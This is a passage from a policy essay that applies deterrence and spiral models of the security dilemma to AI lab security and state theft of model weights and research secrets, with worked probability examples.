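The AI model that the security protects is harder to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair a network or break into one. Jervis made a similar point about land-based nuclear missiles, which a state could use to retaliate against cities or to start a war by destroying the other side's missiles.

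Defences can also free a state to act aggressively elsewhere. Hitler built forts on his western border, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted that the countries of central Europe would change their foreign policies once they saw that France could no longer enter Germany. Similarly, a secure lab might make the United States more willing to exploit a lead in AI, because it would worry less about a rival catching up by theft. A rival that feared this would be reacting more to what the United States planned to do with its lead than to the lab's security.

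A lab can also hide what its models can do, which looks less defensive. Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and that this is why countries commonly ban concealed weapons. A rival that cannot find out what a lab has built may therefore assume it is offensive, even if the lab is only hiding it from competitors.

Jervis combined this question with whether attack or defence has the advantage. If attack is easier but defences are recognisable, peaceful states can protect themselves without frightening anyone, although aggressors may still do well. Lab security seems to be in this position, because thieves probably have the advantage while the leading labs are at or below SL3. If attack is easier and nobody can tell it from defence, even peaceful states "will therefore behave like aggressors". Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close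 to that. Powerful AI models might recreate those conditions if they made surprise attacks more effective. When people disagree about hardening, supporters may be thinking of the security measures and critics of the model being protected.

Recognisably defensive measures do not prove that a state is peaceful. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that when defence has the advantage, states of every kind adopt it, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to show its motives. If lab security came to work well, both a greedy government and a frightened one would want it, so Beijing would learn little about American intentions from seeing it.

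### Greedy, insecure or both

Jervis's two models each describe one kind of adversary. Glaser separated greed from insecurity, which gives four kinds:

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Not greedy | Has little reason to start a conflict, so conciliation is fairly safe | Spiral model: threats frighten it, and reassurance helps |
| Greedy | Deterrence model: concessions embolden it, and firmness is fairly safe | Neither model: it exploits weakness and also reacts badly to threats |

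A state's greed can also make it insecure. Its greedy policies may lead other states to combine against it, and if it forgets that it provoked them, it will feel surrounded. Chinese theft has strengthened the position of Americans who want to restrict chip sales, and Beijing may see those restrictions as unprovoked.

In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Glaser argued that China and Russia are probably each greedy and insecure. He thought China had little reason to fear for its homeland because its size, its nuclear weapons and the Pacific Ocean protect it. But even purely defensive weapons in Taiwan can alarm Beijing, which fears that they would encourage the island to declare independence. Chinese officials regard taking Taiwan by force as a matter of security, though most other governments would call it expansion.

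China's place in the table could therefore change even if its aims did not. As long as AI cannot threaten China's nuclear forces, an American lead in AI endangers China's economy and its position over Taiwan, but probably not its survival. China would have much more to fear from an AI system that could find its missile submarines.

A stronger deterrent can frighten a state that is both greedy and insecure, making it harder to deter. Securing model weights avoids much of this problem because it puts something worth stealing out of reach without threatening anyone. Glaser noted in 1992 that the right policy towards a greedy and insecure state can also be the right policy for a government that doesn't know which model applies. Washington therefore doesn't need to work out what Beijing wants before it protects the weights.

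Russia is Glaser's main example of a mixed state. He suggests that it may have invaded Ukraine both because it believed Ukraine should be Russian and because it felt threatened by NATO's expansion. In his view, NATO's slow approach to Ukrainian membership may have been the worst choice, since it frightened Russia without protecting Ukraine. A government that announced a national project to build superintelligence while its labs were still easy to steal from would make the same mistake. Russia's own AI industry is weak, so it might gain more from a stolen model than China would, if it could get the chips to run it.

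North Korea's known thefts mostly fit the opportunity argument. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and American prosecutors say its workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at American companies. It steals what it can sell or use, wherever that is easy to reach. It is already under such heavy sanctions that the threat of more can hardly matter, so better security is nearly the only way to discourage it. The spiral model explains little here, because North Korea is in no position to race the American labs.

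### The United States under the same tests

The United States also spies on foreign technology companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American officials consider such spying legitimate because, they say, it is not meant to help American companies. Beijing likewise defends distillation as legitimate.

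A Chinese analyst who applied Van Evera's questions to the United States might conclude that it is an aggressor that would see Chinese restraint as weakness. The United States is strong, its gains in AI are as cumulative as China's, and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for unchallenged global dominance in technology.

The deterrence model assumes that the adversary knows the defender is content with the status quo, and China probably doesn't believe this about the United States. The Foreign Affairs article gives the example of President Barack Obama moving more forces to Asia as China's military grew. China saw the move as hostile because it thought the American forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes.

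APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, an essay from a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, asks Americans to consider how each new tariff, military exercise or restriction looks from Beijing, and how far Chinese moves are a response to American ones. This is sensible advice, but following it won't show how much of China's behaviour would continue without any provocation.

If American spies learned that a Chinese lab had built an unreleased model that could find flaws in the American power grid, and that the lab kept it on a poorly guarded server, they would very likely copy it. Most Americans would consider this a reasonable precaution. Chinese spies could make the same case for copying Anthropic's Mythos.

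### What each model predicts

Good Authority's explainer on the two models advises policymakers to specify what evidence would count against their theory. The models make different predictions about three events:

| Event | Deterrence model | Spiral model | Can present evidence check this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab hardens | The rival attempts fewer thefts and grows more cautious in other disputes | The rival takes alarm, speeds up and hides its own work, or considers sabotage | Hardly, because no lab is known to have reached SL4 |
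| A lab stays weak | Theft grows, and the rival acts more boldly elsewhere | Theft continues while it is cheap, with little effect elsewhere | Partly for theft, but not for boldness |
| A theft goes unanswered | The next theft is larger, and the rival tests the victim on other issues | Theft continues, but tension eases and the rival may show restraint in return | Partly, from the distillation campaigns |

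The labs' effort to stop distillation is the best available test of hardening. The reported delay to Zhipu's new model suggests that the defences worked. Beijing has complained about American accusations and threatened to retaliate, but it does not seem to have objected to the labs closing false accounts. This is slight evidence against the spiral model, at least for quiet defences.

The distillation campaigns also provide some evidence about unanswered theft, since they continued after Washington shelved the penalties against DeepSeek. Washington's restraint was not reciprocated on this issue, though it may have shelved the penalties only to protect the trade truce.

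Continued theft does little to decide between the models, because both predict it. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking the two equally likely, and expects continued theft with a probability of 90 per cent under the deterrence model and 80 per cent under the spiral model. Seeing more theft should raise her confidence in the deterrence model only from 50 to 53 per cent. Documents showing that Beijing had acted more boldly in the South China Sea because of weak security at American labs would be stronger evidence, but nobody has published any. If she thought such a discovery 30 per cent likely under the deterrence model and 5 per cent likely under the spiral model, it would raise her confidence from 50 to 86 per cent.

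Glaser's 1992 article complicates the predictions. He argued that a policy can change a rival's behaviour by changing which of its leaders have influence, even if no individual changes their mind. An unpunished theft might strengthen the officials in Beijing who had said that theft was safe. Security that prevented theft might strengthen those who wanted to spend the money on Chinese research instead. In either case, China's behaviour would change without its leaders forming a general opinion of American resolve.

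### Which argument needs which model?

The opportunity argument holds under both models, because even a state that only wants to be safe will steal something valuable if the theft is cheap. Suppose a greedy rival values an AI model at $1 billion, since it could use it to attack other countries' networks and repair its own. A security-seeking rival values the same AI model at $800 million, mostly for repairs. If an attempt costs each of them $50 million, including the expected penalty, the greedy rival breaks even at a 5 per cent chance of success and the security-seeking one at about 6 per cent. Both would try to steal from a lab if their chance of success were 40 per cent, and neither would at 2 per cent.

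The security-seeking rival might also worry about damaging its relations with the victim. Even if it counted that damage as a further $100 million cost, it would break even at about 19 per cent and would still try to rob the weak lab.

The signal argument assumes much more about the rival. A security-seeking state that concluded that Washington lacked resolve would mainly have less to fear, so it would have little reason to press elsewhere. Taiwan is an important exception, since Beijing regards the island as part of its own security and might respond to any sign of American weakness by acting there. The signal argument can therefore hold without a greedy rival, as long as the rival wants to change the status quo.

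But the deterrence model still requires the rival to believe that poor security at a company shows how the United States would behave in a war, and research on military disputes gives little support to inferences of that kind. Jervis wrote that states ask how likely the other side is to stand firm in a particular dispute more than they judge its resolve in general.

The most serious objection to this conclusion is that the opportunity argument treats the AI model's value to the rival as fixed. In the spiral model, hardening frightens the rival and makes it want the AI model more. This is a real possibility, since East Germany stole more as Western embargoes tightened. Hardening could then fail to reduce the number of theft attempts.

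The deterrent effect of security depends on what the lab protects. If the value of what could be stolen rises by the same factor as the chance of success falls, and costs stay the same, an attempt is as attractive as before.

Strong security for model weights might reduce a spy's chance of success from 40 to 5 per cent. The rival would then have to value the weights eight times as highly to be as tempted to steal them as before, and even then seven out of eight thefts that would once have succeeded would fail. Fear might raise the weights' value that much if the rival thought its survival was at stake, but probably not for an ordinary commercial model. The opportunity argument for hardening is strongest when security greatly reduces the chance of success and the rival doesn't think its survival is at stake.

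Research secrets are harder to protect because they are in people's heads. If tighter rules halve the chance of a successful theft, from 40 to 20 per cent, the rival only has to want the secrets twice as much for the attempt to be as attractive as before. Some of the measures are also easy to see, and dismissing Chinese researchers could convince Beijing that Washington was preparing for conflict. Secrets can leak through apparently normal academic work too. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that a Chinese institute had funded British AI research and passed it to China's main spy agency, according to Mint. More than 100 academics may have helped without knowing it. Hardening the labs would not stop this, so the rival would still have an easy way to learn some of what it wanted.

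The objection is strongest for secrecy about capabilities. A large AI project is hard to hide, so secrecy might only reduce a rival's chance of learning the truth from 50 to 40 per cent. A 25 per cent increase in the rival's desire to know would cancel the effect. A frightened state also particularly needs this information to decide whether to race, negotiate or attack. Hiding capabilities could therefore attract more spies, even if the rival had no wish to expand.

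A lab could reduce the risk from both frightened and greedy rivals by securing its weights and publishing honest test results. The results would reassure a frightened rival if they showed that the model was less dangerous than the rival had feared. They would also show a greedy rival which models were worth stealing, so the lab would need strong security before publishing them.
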